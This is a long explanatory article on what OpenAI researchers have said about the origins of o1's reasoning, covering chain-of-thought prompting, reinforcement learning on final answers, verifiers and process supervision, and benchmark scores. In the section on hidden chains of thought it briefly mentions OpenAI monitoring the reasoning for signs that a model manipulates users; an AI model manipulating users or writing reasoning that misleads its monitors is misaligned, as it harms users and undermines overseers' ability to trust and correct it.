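# What OpenAI researchers have said about the origins of o1's reasoning

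## What o1 is and what OpenAI said when it released it

OpenAI o1 is a large language model that writes out a long passage of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released an early version called o1-preview on 12 September 2024, along with a smaller and faster model, o1-mini. The full o1 followed in December. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, and it did far better on exams in mathematics, programming and science than GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time.

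OpenAI published little about how it made o1, so the evidence for where its reasoning came from is largely remarks by the people who built it. Three lines of work might deserve credit: reinforcement learning to train a model's written reasoning, OpenAI's research on checking mathematical solutions step by step, and researcher Noam Brown's earlier work on game-playing programs.

### Basic concepts

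A language model begins as a pre-trained model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. It answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation however hard the question is, so a model that goes straight to the answer can do very little computation before giving it. If the model first writes out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, it gets more steps, and each step can build on the text it has already written.

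Giambattista Parascandolo, an o1 researcher, described an early experiment with GPT-3 in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk he gave with two colleagues on 3 October. In 2021 he had asked GPT-3 about a shop that sold 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilos a bag. GPT-3 answered 46 kilos, which is the number of bags. When he changed only the prompt, telling it to think about the problem first, it worked out 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and reached the correct total of 322. On the day o1 was released, the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described it as a specialised extension of this "think step by step" trick.

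OpenAI added reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model tries things and an algorithm makes the behaviour that earns reward more likely. Parascandolo's colleague Ahmed El-Kishky said in the same talk that chains of thought trained this way are longer and better than those that come from prompting, and that new habits emerge in them. One is backtracking, which means noticing a mistake within the chain of thought and trying another way. He illustrated this with a cipher puzzle in which the model had one coded phrase with its solution and had to decode another. It counted letters, considered anagrams and simple substitution, dropped both, and eventually found that each pair of coded letters stood for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet.

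OpenAI's researchers repeatedly use two more terms when discussing o1, train-time compute and test-time compute. Train-time compute is the computation used in training, which in OpenAI's writing about o1 means the reinforcement learning in particular. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering a question. According to Parascandolo, earlier models gained almost nothing from more test-time compute. He said GPT-2 would have solved roughly the same problems with months to think as with a few milliseconds, and he thought much the same of GPT-3 and GPT-4. o1, by contrast, gave better answers when it had more time.

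### The September 2024 post

OpenAI's central claim in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a post that shares its title with the later talk, was that o1 learned to use its chain of thought productively through large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI called the training process "highly data-efficient" and said that during it the model learns to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and switch approach when the current one fails. OpenAI was describing its own system, and it supported the description with sample chains of thought and many test scores.

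The best-known evidence is a pair of plots showing o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One plot varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies the compute used at test time. Accuracy climbs smoothly in both. Each equal step along a logarithmic axis multiplies the compute by the same factor, so a steady climb means that each further gain takes several times as much compute as the one before. OpenAI's text gives no compute figures for either plot.

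The plots measure accuracy with a single answer per question, so the rise in the test-time plot comes from more thinking before one answer, rather than from the cruder method of using compute to generate many answers and pick among them. This is evidence that o1 makes use of a longer chain of thought, and the training plot is evidence that reinforcement learning improved the model. Neither plot shows what the algorithm rewarded. In *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI later reported that it had increased both training and test-time compute by another order of magnitude for o1's successor, o3, and still saw clear gains.

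OpenAI also tried the cruder method of sampling many answers to each problem and selecting one, which raised o1's scores on the AIME. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems (1.8 out of 15), while o1 solved 74% (11.1) with one sample per problem. o1's score rose to 83% (12.5) when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 samples, and to 93% (13.9) when it re-ranked 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function. OpenAI opened the post by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the US, a ranking based on the score that used 1,000 samples per problem.

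These scores are now out of date. Willison reported that an experimental OpenAI model later solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The appendix to the post has a fuller comparison, including the preview model that people could actually use that September.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one sample | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
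| AIME 2024, consensus of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH (competition problems), one sample | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), one sample | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), percentile among humans | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

The main text gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%, which matches neither of the figures in the appendix. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it hardly affects the comparison. The gains also varied by subject. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks.

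The learned scoring function is the one component in the post that resembles OpenAI's earlier research on verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions. It appears again in the section on programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on coding and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants could make 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose 50 using the public test cases, model-generated test cases, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 if it had chosen at random. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

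In both cases, the scoring function picks among finished attempts. OpenAI did not say how it trained this function, whether the function scores whole solutions or separate steps, or whether it used anything similar to train o1. So the post shows that OpenAI was still using learned scorers in 2024, but not whether they helped produce o1's reasoning.

### What OpenAI left out

In the post, OpenAI named no algorithm beyond "reinforcement learning". It did not say whether the reward came from a check of the final answer, a model's judgement of each step, human ratings or some mixture. It also did not describe the problems it trained o1 on or the research that led to the model.

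The post's references don't fill this gap either. Its three footnotes are attached to the words "frontier models", "MATH" and "Elo rating", all in passages about test results. The sentences on reinforcement learning have none. The mention of MATH does lead indirectly to older OpenAI work. According to a note in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public code for running such tests, the company evaluates models from o1 onwards on a set called MATH-500. *OPDArena* (2026), an unrelated paper on training methods, identifies that set as the part of MATH that Hunter Lightman and colleagues released. Lightman's group did OpenAI's best-known research on process supervision, meaning feedback on each step of the reasoning. But the connection here is only a shared test set, which doesn't show that OpenAI used process supervision to train o1.

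On the same day, OpenAI published a system card, which is mainly about safety testing but has a short section on data and training. In that section, OpenAI (2024) repeated that it had trained the o1 family with reinforcement learning. It also listed broad categories of pre-training data: public web data and open datasets, including "reasoning data" and scientific literature, along with material from paid partnerships and datasets built in-house. Again, it did not describe the problems or rewards used in the reinforcement learning. The card's 40 references include four on whether a chain of thought faithfully reflects how a model reaches its answer, but they do not include any OpenAI papers on verifiers or process supervision, or the 2022 paper that made chain-of-thought prompting famous.

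Omissions from a reference list are weak evidence about o1's origins, because safety documents cite safety research and a company that wants to protect a method has reason not to cite the work behind it. But the omissions mean that nobody can establish those origins from the release documents alone.

Outsiders who tried to work out how o1 was trained disagreed about whether it had learned from human examples. Within days of the release, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about the training and reported that observers believed it had used human-produced examples of step-by-step reasoning. Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, assumed that o1 had not learned by following expert examples. Their slides interpret OpenAI's one-sentence claim phrase by phrase. They took "reinforcement learning" to mean that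 the reward came from problems with checkable answers, "chain of thought" to mean that the extra computation at test time happens in the text the model generates, and "data-efficient" to mean that the set of training problems was limited.

That still left them with four candidate methods. OpenAI might have sampled many chains of thought and trained on the successful ones, or used rewards for individual steps to guide the sampling. It might also have run a guided search like that of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, or trained the model on failed attempts joined to their corrections. Rush and Ritter listed points for and against each method, and said they relied on conversations with experts, the published literature and rumours on social media. Two of the candidates closely match process supervision and the kind of search used in games, so in autumn 2024 a careful reader of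 the public record could not rule out any of the lines of work that people now credit.

### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

Users of o1 do not see its actual chain of thought. ChatGPT shows a summary written by a model. Developers who paid for access in 2024 saw even less. Willison complained that OpenAI billed them for the hidden "reasoning tokens" without showing them the tokens.

OpenAI explained in the post why it hid the raw chain of thought from users. It hoped to monitor the chain, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Monitoring is only useful if the text reflects the model's real reasoning, and training the model to make the text presentable could make it less accurate. OpenAI therefore wrote that it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". Without that training, the chain might contain objectionable material,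 which the company did not want to show users. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and conceded that the decision had disadvantages.

The remark about training is one of the few in the post that bear on method. It covers only policy compliance and user preferences, so it does not rule out process supervision, which can reward mathematically correct steps in the chain of thought. Even on policy, the post is unclear, because in its safety section OpenAI reported good results from "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" and from teaching the model to reason about safety rules. It did not explain how it had done this without training policy compliance onto the chain of thought.

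Competitive advantage is the reason that applies most widely. Willison took it to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their own models on o1's reasoning. OpenAI used the phrase only about the raw chains of thought, but it plainly has the same interest in protecting the method that produced them. o1 researchers who speak in public are discussing their employer's trade secret, so their silence about a technique is poor evidence that OpenAI didn't use it. When they do give credit, they tend to do so in general terms.

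### The contributor list

On its page of o1 contributions, OpenAI listed 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research, followed by a leadership group of seven in which only Jerry Tworek is labeled "overall". Long lists of core contributors and other contributors come next, then managers, executives and safety teams. Names in each group are alphabetical by first name, so their order doesn't indicate importance. OpenAI did not define "foundational" or state on the page what each researcher did.

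The list is good evidence of who was involved. The bibliography in Rush and Ritter's slides gives ten authors for the 2023 paper on process supervision by Lightman and colleagues, and four of them are among the 21 people listed: Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever. The list also includes Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 chain-of-thought paper, and Noam Brown, who had earlier built a champion poker program.

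The list of contributors doesn't show which methods went into o1. Each of the three lines of work has an author among the foundational contributors, so the list supports all three equally. Researchers also change subjects. Cobbe could have brought step-by-step feedback into o1's training or worked on something unrelated to his earlier papers, and OpenAI would have listed him in the same place either way. Anyone at the company could also have used a technique from a published paper, even if its inventors weren't involved.

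Parascandolo went a little further in the October talk, three weeks after the release. He showed slides from his first months at OpenAI in 2021 about asking a model to think before it answers. He said they covered some of the ingredients he had contributed early on, and that many other people had worked on other components. His account deals more with the idea o1 started from than with the training that made it work.

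## Chain of thought trained by reinforcement learning

GPT-3 solved Parascandolo's shop problem, (29 + 17) × 7, only when he told it to think first. The people who built o1 credit this written thinking for o1's reasoning more often than they credit anything else. They nearly always mention it together with the reinforcement learning that came later, because prompting alone was unreliable.

### The prompting experiments

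Other old slides in OpenAI's October 2024 talk show that asking GPT-3 to reason step by step helped, but not reliably. Parascandolo told GPT-3 that he had a clarinet, a piano and a dog, and asked how many musical instruments he had. GPT-3 often answered one. When he asked it to think first, it went through the items, wrote that a piano was not an instrument, and answered one again. When he told it more firmly to break the problem down step by step, it answered two, though not every time. He also asked it to count a long list of objects, starting with a chair, a lamp and an oven. It answered 20, and gave a probability of only 2% to the right answer, which he remembered as 14. When he told it to work step by step, it went through the list and reached 14.

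An audience member asked why a few extra words should help. Parascandolo cited both the extra computation and the wording. The phrase "think step by step" tends to appear with text that breaks a problem down, so it steers even a weak model towards writing that kind of text.

These slides were internal, so we have only his word that they date from 2021. The published record starts in January 2022 with the chain-of-thought paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who were then at Google. They put a few solved problems with the reasoning written out in the prompt, rather than an instruction, and the model imitated the pattern. Later versions of the paper include results for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Eight such examples raised its score from about 18% to about 57% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that OpenAI had released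 in 2021. Small models gained little or nothing.

Wei later moved to OpenAI, as did Hyung Won Chung, who had led a 2022 Google paper on fine-tuning models with data that included written-out chains of thought. OpenAI lists both as foundational contributors to o1. But if Parascandolo's date is right, OpenAI was already trying the bare instruction before Wei's paper appeared, so the idea may not have come from Google.

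### Why OpenAI wanted something other than size

Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer (the network design behind nearly all large language models) and one of the seven members of o1's leadership group, described the motive for reasoning models in OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models*, an October 2025 talk. At some point between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, he and his colleagues checked how models of different sizes did on GSM8K. The models reached about 35%. When the team extended the trend, a score of 60% seemed to require a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters, roughly a thousand times GPT-3's 175 billion, and the internet did not have enough text to train one. Getting to 90% looked extremely expensive. So they asked whether they could make a model more powerful without adding layers, which Kaiser said led them to reasoning models.

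When PaLM wrote out its reasoning, it scored close to 60% with less than a hundredth of the projected parameters, so such a projection can be badly wrong for models that do this. The comparison is rough because PaLM differed from GPT-3 in more than its prompt. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems," which introduced GSM8K, started from the same slow gains with size and proposed verifiers. The slow gains in Kaiser's account therefore explain why OpenAI wanted an alternative to size, but not why it chose chain of thought trained by reinforcement learning.

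Kaiser also made a more theoretical argument for chains of thought. In a transformer, each token can draw on every token before it, so the computation needed to process *n* tokens grows roughly as *n*². For a model that answers at once, *n* depends mostly on the length of the question. A model that writes out a chain of thought first can make *n* arbitrarily large, which gives it more working space and more computation. This is slower, because the model has to produce the tokens one after another and extra processors don't help much with that.

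The other motive he stressed was learning from less data. In Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, a podcast interview from after o1's release, Mark Chen, another member of the o1 leadership group and now OpenAI's chief research officer, also called this one of the big motivations for working on reasoning, because fields such as drug discovery will never have as much data as the whole internet.

Kaiser's evidence was that o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o on the AIME. GPT-4o had a low score after training on most of the internet, and reinforcement learning on a much smaller set of mathematics and coding problems produced the improvement. He quoted scores for the most common answer among 64 samples, which overstate what either model achieves in one attempt. Reinforcement learning also reduces the number of problems needed rather than the amount of computation, since a model can write many different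 chains of thought for a single problem, in effect generating its own training text.

### Why prompting was not enough

Parascandolo's own explanation was that prompted chains were fragile and short, and that better ones were hard to find because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". A textbook proof, for example, leaves out the false starts that came before it. A model that learns to predict published text is therefore trained on many finished arguments but very little of the thinking that produced them. He said many people had hoped to solve this by using RL to have the model develop its own way of reasoning, which OpenAI eventually did with o1.

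Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, separately gave the same reason in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an interview after o3's release in April 2025. He used the example of multiplying two five-digit numbers, which most people can do with a scratch pad but almost nobody can do instantly. He said nearly all the available data records the end of such a process, so the model had to work out the chain of thought for itself. He mentioned step-by-step prompting as one of the early public signs of the idea. Both men were speaking in hindsight, and as former colleagues they may simply share the company's account. Still, the reason is specific, and it explains why OpenAI would choose RL over collecting more text.

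An obvious alternative to RL is to pay people to write out their thinking and train on that. In what appears to be OpenAI's launch video for o1, one researcher describes the "aha moment" of seeing that a model trained with RL to generate and hone its own chains of thought "can do even better than having humans write chains of thought for it". The quotation comes from a copy of the video on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, with automatic captions that don't name the speakers.

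The remark bears on whether o1 learned from human examples, the question that divided outsiders in autumn 2024. It suggests that OpenAI had human-written chains to compare against and found that RL worked better. o1 could still have been trained on some human examples first and then improved on them. Natalie Cone, who hosted Kaiser's talk for OpenAI, said that the first 2,000 members of its forum had contributed to post-training, some of them to what became the reasoning model. She didn't say what kind of data they had supplied.

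When someone asked Parascandolo whether changes in the training data could explain o1's gains, he said no and added that the same data would not have worked as well without the new algorithm.

### How the training loop works

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning on chains of thought goes like this:

1. The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes several chains of thought, each ending in an answer. It picks tokens partly at random, so the chains differ.
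2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the chains that ended correctly become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The adjusted model writes new chains for new problems, and the process repeats.

OpenAI has not disclosed the algorithm it used for o1. The textbook form of the third step is the policy gradient:

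$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward the model earns with them.
- $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The algorithm moves the parameters a small step in the direction of $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$.
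- $x$ is a problem drawn from the training set $D$, and $y$ is everything the model writes in response, both chain and answer.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $y$ when given $x$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The dot in $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ means all possible responses.
- $R(x,y)$ is the reward, here 1 or 0.
- $b(x)$ is a baseline, commonly the average reward on that problem, so that a chain counts as good only if it did better than usual.
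- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and responses. In practice the algorithm estimates it from a sample.

Suppose a model writes four chains for the potato problem, ending in 46, 322, 322 and 203. The rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the baseline is ½. The term $R - b$ is +½ for the two correct chains and −½ for the two incorrect ones, so the update makes the correct chains more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

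Kaiser explained why ordinary training can't train a chain of thought. In pre-training, the error in predicting the next word is a smooth function of the parameters, so the algorithm can calculate how to reduce it. A chain of thought involves choosing discrete words, and a small change in the parameters either leaves a choice unchanged or switches it to another word. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it differentiates only the probability of the chain, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number.

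The formula also has two weaknesses. One is that it gives every token in a chain the same weight. The log probability of a chain is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and the same bracket multiplies every term. So if a chain contains a blunder but reaches the correct answer, 322, by luck, the algorithm reinforces the blunder too. Process supervision is one attempt to fix this.

The other weakness appears when all the chains fail. Every reward and the baseline are then 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. RL can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. GPT-3 gave the right count of objects a probability of 2%, and at that success rate a hundred attempts would contain about two correct answers to learn from. Anything that raises the rate beforehand, such as better pre-training or a habit of working in steps, gives RL more to reinforce. That fits Kaiser's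 statement that a reasoning model has to start from a pre-trained model that "has already some idea how to reason". He named GPT-4 as an example.

Hongyu Ren, the third speaker in OpenAI's October 2024 talk, said the team gave reasoning-related data more weight when pre-training o1-mini, then put the model through the same high-compute RL process. So o1-mini's ability came partly from the choice of pre-training data.

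### What the researchers said about the reward

Kaiser gave the clearest description of the reward. The training data contains the correct answer, or a checker decides whether the model's answer is correct, and the algorithm reinforces the chains of thought that led to correct answers. The checker may accept an answer that says "more or less the same" as the reference. Kaiser called the need for checkable answers the main remaining obstacle, since nobody has a way to mark a joke told in a bar as correct.

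Kaiser said that models are trained this way "currently", and he was speaking in October 2025, more than a year after o1-preview came out. He may have had o1 in mind as well, and he moved straight on to o1's AIME scores as an example of what the approach can do. But his words don't establish that OpenAI rewarded o1 for correct answers alone, or that it never also scored the steps.

The speakers in October 2024 were less forthcoming. An audience member asked whether o1 was good mainly at mathematics because its reward model had focused on mathematics. The speakers replied that o1 was a general-purpose model that also did well in coding, science and law exams, but they did not address the reward model. When another audience member asked about using tools to check reasoning steps, El-Kishky said that tools were on the horizon and that he couldn't share much more.

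### Error correction

GPT-3's mistake about the piano is typical of prompted chains. It wrote down a false statement and continued from it to the wrong total. One of the unnamed researchers in the VoiceTube captions had spent much of their time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and was always frustrated that the models never seemed to question their own work. When the team trained one of the early o1 models, it scored higher on their mathematics tests, and the researcher saw in its reasoning that it had started to question itself.

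The training loop could produce the backtracking that El-Kishky called emergent without anyone rewarding corrections directly. If a pre-trained model occasionally writes something like "wait, that's wrong" and then fixes the mistake, those chains will reach the right answer more often than chains that leave the mistake in place. The algorithm reinforces everything in the chains that end correctly, including the checking.

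In the chain of thought that OpenAI published for El-Kishky's cipher puzzle, o1 counts 30 letters in the coded phrase and 15 in its solution, a clue that the coded letters work in pairs. It then considers a letter-for-letter mapping, which those counts have already ruled out. A person solving the puzzle might well do the same, but would probably leave that step out of the written solution.

"Emergent" is El-Kishky's description, and outsiders cannot check it against the training data. Rush and Ritter's four candidate methods included training the model on failed attempts joined to their corrections, which would have taught backtracking directly. El-Kishky's account makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later reported self-correction in its R1 work after RL on final answers. This gives El-Kishky's account some outside support, since it shows that the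 effect is at least possible.

The model stops learning when training ends. When asked whether a model that is "thinking" is doing reinforcement learning, El-Kishky described it as using computation to explore different avenues within the chain of thought. Ren added that users don't need to tell o1 to think step by step, because its training already taught it to.

The researchers don't quite agree on how suddenly o1's reasoning emerged. A speaker in the launch video remembered a moment when the team put more compute into RL than before (transcribed as "our L" in the captions) and first got coherent chains of thought that looked meaningfully different. Three weeks later, a speaker in the October talk said that progress had been very smooth, with no day on which it suddenly worked. These accounts could both be true if progress was gradual and the remembered moment was when someone first read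 the output closely.

### When the work began

McGrew gave the most precise dates. He said OpenAI was starting to experiment with test-time compute in 2020, just after training GPT-3, and "really started developing the idea of reasoning" in 2021, after a group of staff had left to found Anthropic. Parascandolo says he joined to work on reasoning that same year. Kaiser said only that the team had worked on it for a few years before o1's release. None of these statements dates from before o1, but they are consistent and place the start well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

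Several of the people in charge had used reinforcement learning before they applied it to language. Chen told Arm that in some of his first projects he trained networks to play Atari games. McGrew worked on OpenAI's robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. He said that some ideas from that work were later used in large language models, but didn't say which ones.

Jerry Tworek, whom OpenAI lists as o1's overall lead, also came from robotics, according to the chapter list of The MAD Podcast's October 2025 interview with him, *How GPT-5 Thinks*. The programme's description says he explains that pre-training and RL are both essential. The hosts of Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), recorded days after he announced his departure in January, write that he worked on the project when it was called Q*, before it became Strawberry and then o1. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top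 researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, which summarises the same interview, reports that Tworek at first thought scaling up RL would lead directly to artificial general intelligence, but later decided that it would also take continuous learning and multimodal perception. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that he regarded RL as the most important part.

Chen gave a broader survey in a late 2024 talk, which survives in a listener's notes in Chinese, *Mark Chen 演講筆記 teaching GPTs to reason* (2024). He began with Wei's chain-of-thought prompting, then covered taking the most common of many answers, giving models tools, Lightman's step-by-step verification, and searching over a tree of possible thoughts. He then turned to o1, which the listener summarized as "RL+CoT" (reinforcement learning plus chain of thought). The notes don't record him calling any of the earlier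 papers an ancestor of o1.

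## Process supervision and the research on mathematics

Before o1, OpenAI's mathematics researchers spent years studying how to tell a good solution from a bad one. They had one model write solutions and trained a second, the verifier, to score them. OpenAI published two papers on this, in 2021 and 2023, and many of the people involved later worked on o1.

### Picking the best of many solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that language models "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". A model that makes a mistake early in a solution usually continues from it, as GPT-3 did in the piano example. They proposed having the model make many attempts and a verifier choose one.

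OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to solve GSM8K problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. A program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and the researchers trained a second GPT-3 model, the verifier, to predict those marks. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to a new problem and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

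The verifier estimated after every token whether the solution would be correct. Reinforcement learning researchers call this running estimate a value function. Scoring every token worked better than giving a single score at the end, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it pushed the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

Two smaller results also bear on o1. When the team fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give answers without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. This was evidence that written reasoning helps, and OpenAI published it three months before Wei's chain-of-thought paper. Under the heading "Test Time Compute", the team also measured how accuracy changed as the model wrote more solutions per problem. With the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to 400 and then fell, apparently because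 a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly.

### Feedback on each step

Marking solutions by their answers alone accepts some that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested an alternative on MATH, a much harder set of competition problems. They trained one verifier with outcome supervision, as in 2021, and another with process supervision. For process supervision, people read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 labels, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

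Because human labels are expensive, the team mostly collected them for solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The verifier must have scored at least one step in each of these incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions at random required about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same results.

The finished verifier gives each step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being correct. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities over all $T$ steps:

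$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Suppose a model writes two solutions to the potato problem, and a verifier assigns the probabilities below.

| Step | Solution A | Probability | Solution B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 × 7 = 203 | 0.98 | 29 × 7 = 203 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 17 × 7 = 119 | 0.97 | 17 × 7 = 129 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 203 + 119 = 322 | 0.98 | 203 + 129 = 322 | 0.15 |
| Score | | 0.93 | | 0.01 |

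Solution B contains two mistakes that cancel out. Outcome supervision would mark both solutions correct, but the product of the step probabilities clearly distinguishes them.

In the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the team had kept out of training. The process-supervised verifier chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. In a talk that July, OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023), Lightman reported 72.4% for the outcome-supervised verifier and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process-supervised verifier scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised verifier and 61.3% for the most common answer.

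The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller, controlled comparison. Small verifiers learned from identical sets of solutions, with the large process-supervised verifier supplying labels in place of humans. Process supervision again performed better. Outcome supervision improved when the large verifier rejected solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so those false positives explain part of the gap. In his talk, more than a year before o1, Lightman, the paper's lead author, attributed the rest to the richer feedback from step labels and said that with much more data, outcome supervision might catch up.

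The advantage also seems to depend on scale. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K and found them about equally accurate. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to having collected many more step labels.

### Whether the solver learned from the verifier

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used step-by-step feedback to train a verifier, which chose among solutions written by a fixed GPT-4 model. They deliberately left out improving that model with RL, which they called "a natural next step". They did fine-tune it briefly on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, but only to teach it to put each step on a new line. The experiment did not make GPT-4 better at reasoning, so o1 does not look like a larger version of the same work.

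In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI described generating many solutions and picking the one the verifier ranked highest. Earlier on the same page, the company wrote that it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which is easy to misread as RL applied to the solver.

The 2021 method is closer to the RL loop for chains of thought in that both have a model write many solutions and a program mark their final answers. Cobbe and colleagues used the marks to train a separate verifier, whereas the RL loop uses them to train the solver. The 2021 paper could therefore have led to o1 without process supervision as an intermediate step.

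The 2023 scoring rule would also have worked badly for o1. It scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct, so a chain of thought that corrects a false statement and reaches the right answer would still score low. Used as a reward, the rule would discourage backtracking. It would also penalise length, since 300 steps, each with a 0.99 probability of being correct, would score only about 0.05. Lightman and colleagues noted a slight bias against longer solutions, which mattered little for the short ones they were ranking. OpenAI could have changed the rule, for instance by giving credit for corrections, so this is only an argument against reusing it as published.

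### The people who worked on both

The case for descent rests mainly on people. Besides the four authors of the 2023 paper who are foundational contributors to o1, OpenAI's credits list Bowen Baker as a contributor, so half of the paper's ten authors worked on the model. (The credits also include a Leike, but this is Reimar Leike, not the paper's Jan Leike.)

The overlap with the 2021 paper is larger, at seven of its twelve authors. Cobbe and Kosaraju are foundational contributors, while Mark Chen, Łukasz Kaiser and Jerry Tworek are in the leadership group. Christopher Hesse is in supporting leadership, a separate group, and Mo Bavarian is a contributor. Tworek, o1's overall lead, had worked on verifiers three years before o1.

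In the acknowledgements of the 2023 paper, Lightman and colleagues thanked Parascandolo and Daniel Selsam for helping to build MathMix, a collection of mathematical text on which the team trained its models before the main experiment. They also thanked Jonathan Gordon and Francis Song for feedback. All four became foundational contributors to o1. Counting them, eight of the 21 people in that group had some part in the paper.

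People who knew process supervision this well also knew its costs, so they could have dropped the method as easily as built on it.

### Lightman's account

In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from soon after the 2024 release, Lightman described how he came to believe in o1. He had been at OpenAI for about two and a half years and had mostly worked on making models better at mathematics. His team had built "various different bespoke systems" to do this. Then they trained a model with a new method, plus "a bunch of fixes and changes", and it scored higher on their mathematics tests than any of those systems.

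When he read the model's chains of thought, he saw that it would get stuck, write that something was wrong and look for another way forward. He had been waiting a long time to see backtracking and had doubted he ever would, because a language model just keeps predicting the next token.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had started from the same limitation, that the solver can't recover from a mistake. They worked around it by using a second model, a verifier, to throw out the failed attempts. The verifier is less necessary once the solver can backtrack.

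Lightman did not mention process supervision, either as part of the new method or as one of the systems it beat. The 2023 verifier was his main published work on mathematics, so he probably counted it among the bespoke systems. If so, o1 was a departure from process supervision. But he never defined "this method", and his hosts acknowledged that the researchers could say only so much about how o1 worked. When one host asked whether the method of reasoning changed with how easy an answer was to verify, Lightman replied by talking about releasing o1 to see what people did with it.

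In the same interview, Noam Brown said that he had changed his mind at about the same time as Lightman, and that backtracking had appeared almost by itself once the model could think for longer.

Lightman's turning point is compatible with the smooth progress a colleague described in October 2024, because someone can become convinced on a particular day even if the model improves steadily. Another speaker at that OpenAI talk had an "aha moment" when he read the chains of thought and recognised his own way of solving problems. Lightman's story closely resembles that of the unnamed researcher in the launch video, so that researcher may well be Lightman.

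### DeepSeek-R1

The best outside evidence on whether a model needs step-by-step rewards to reason like o1 comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published four months after o1-preview, describes R1-Zero, a model trained by RL without first being shown worked solutions. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per problem and rewarded correct final answers, with an extra reward for following the required layout. It used no learned reward model for reasoning, either to score answers or to score steps.

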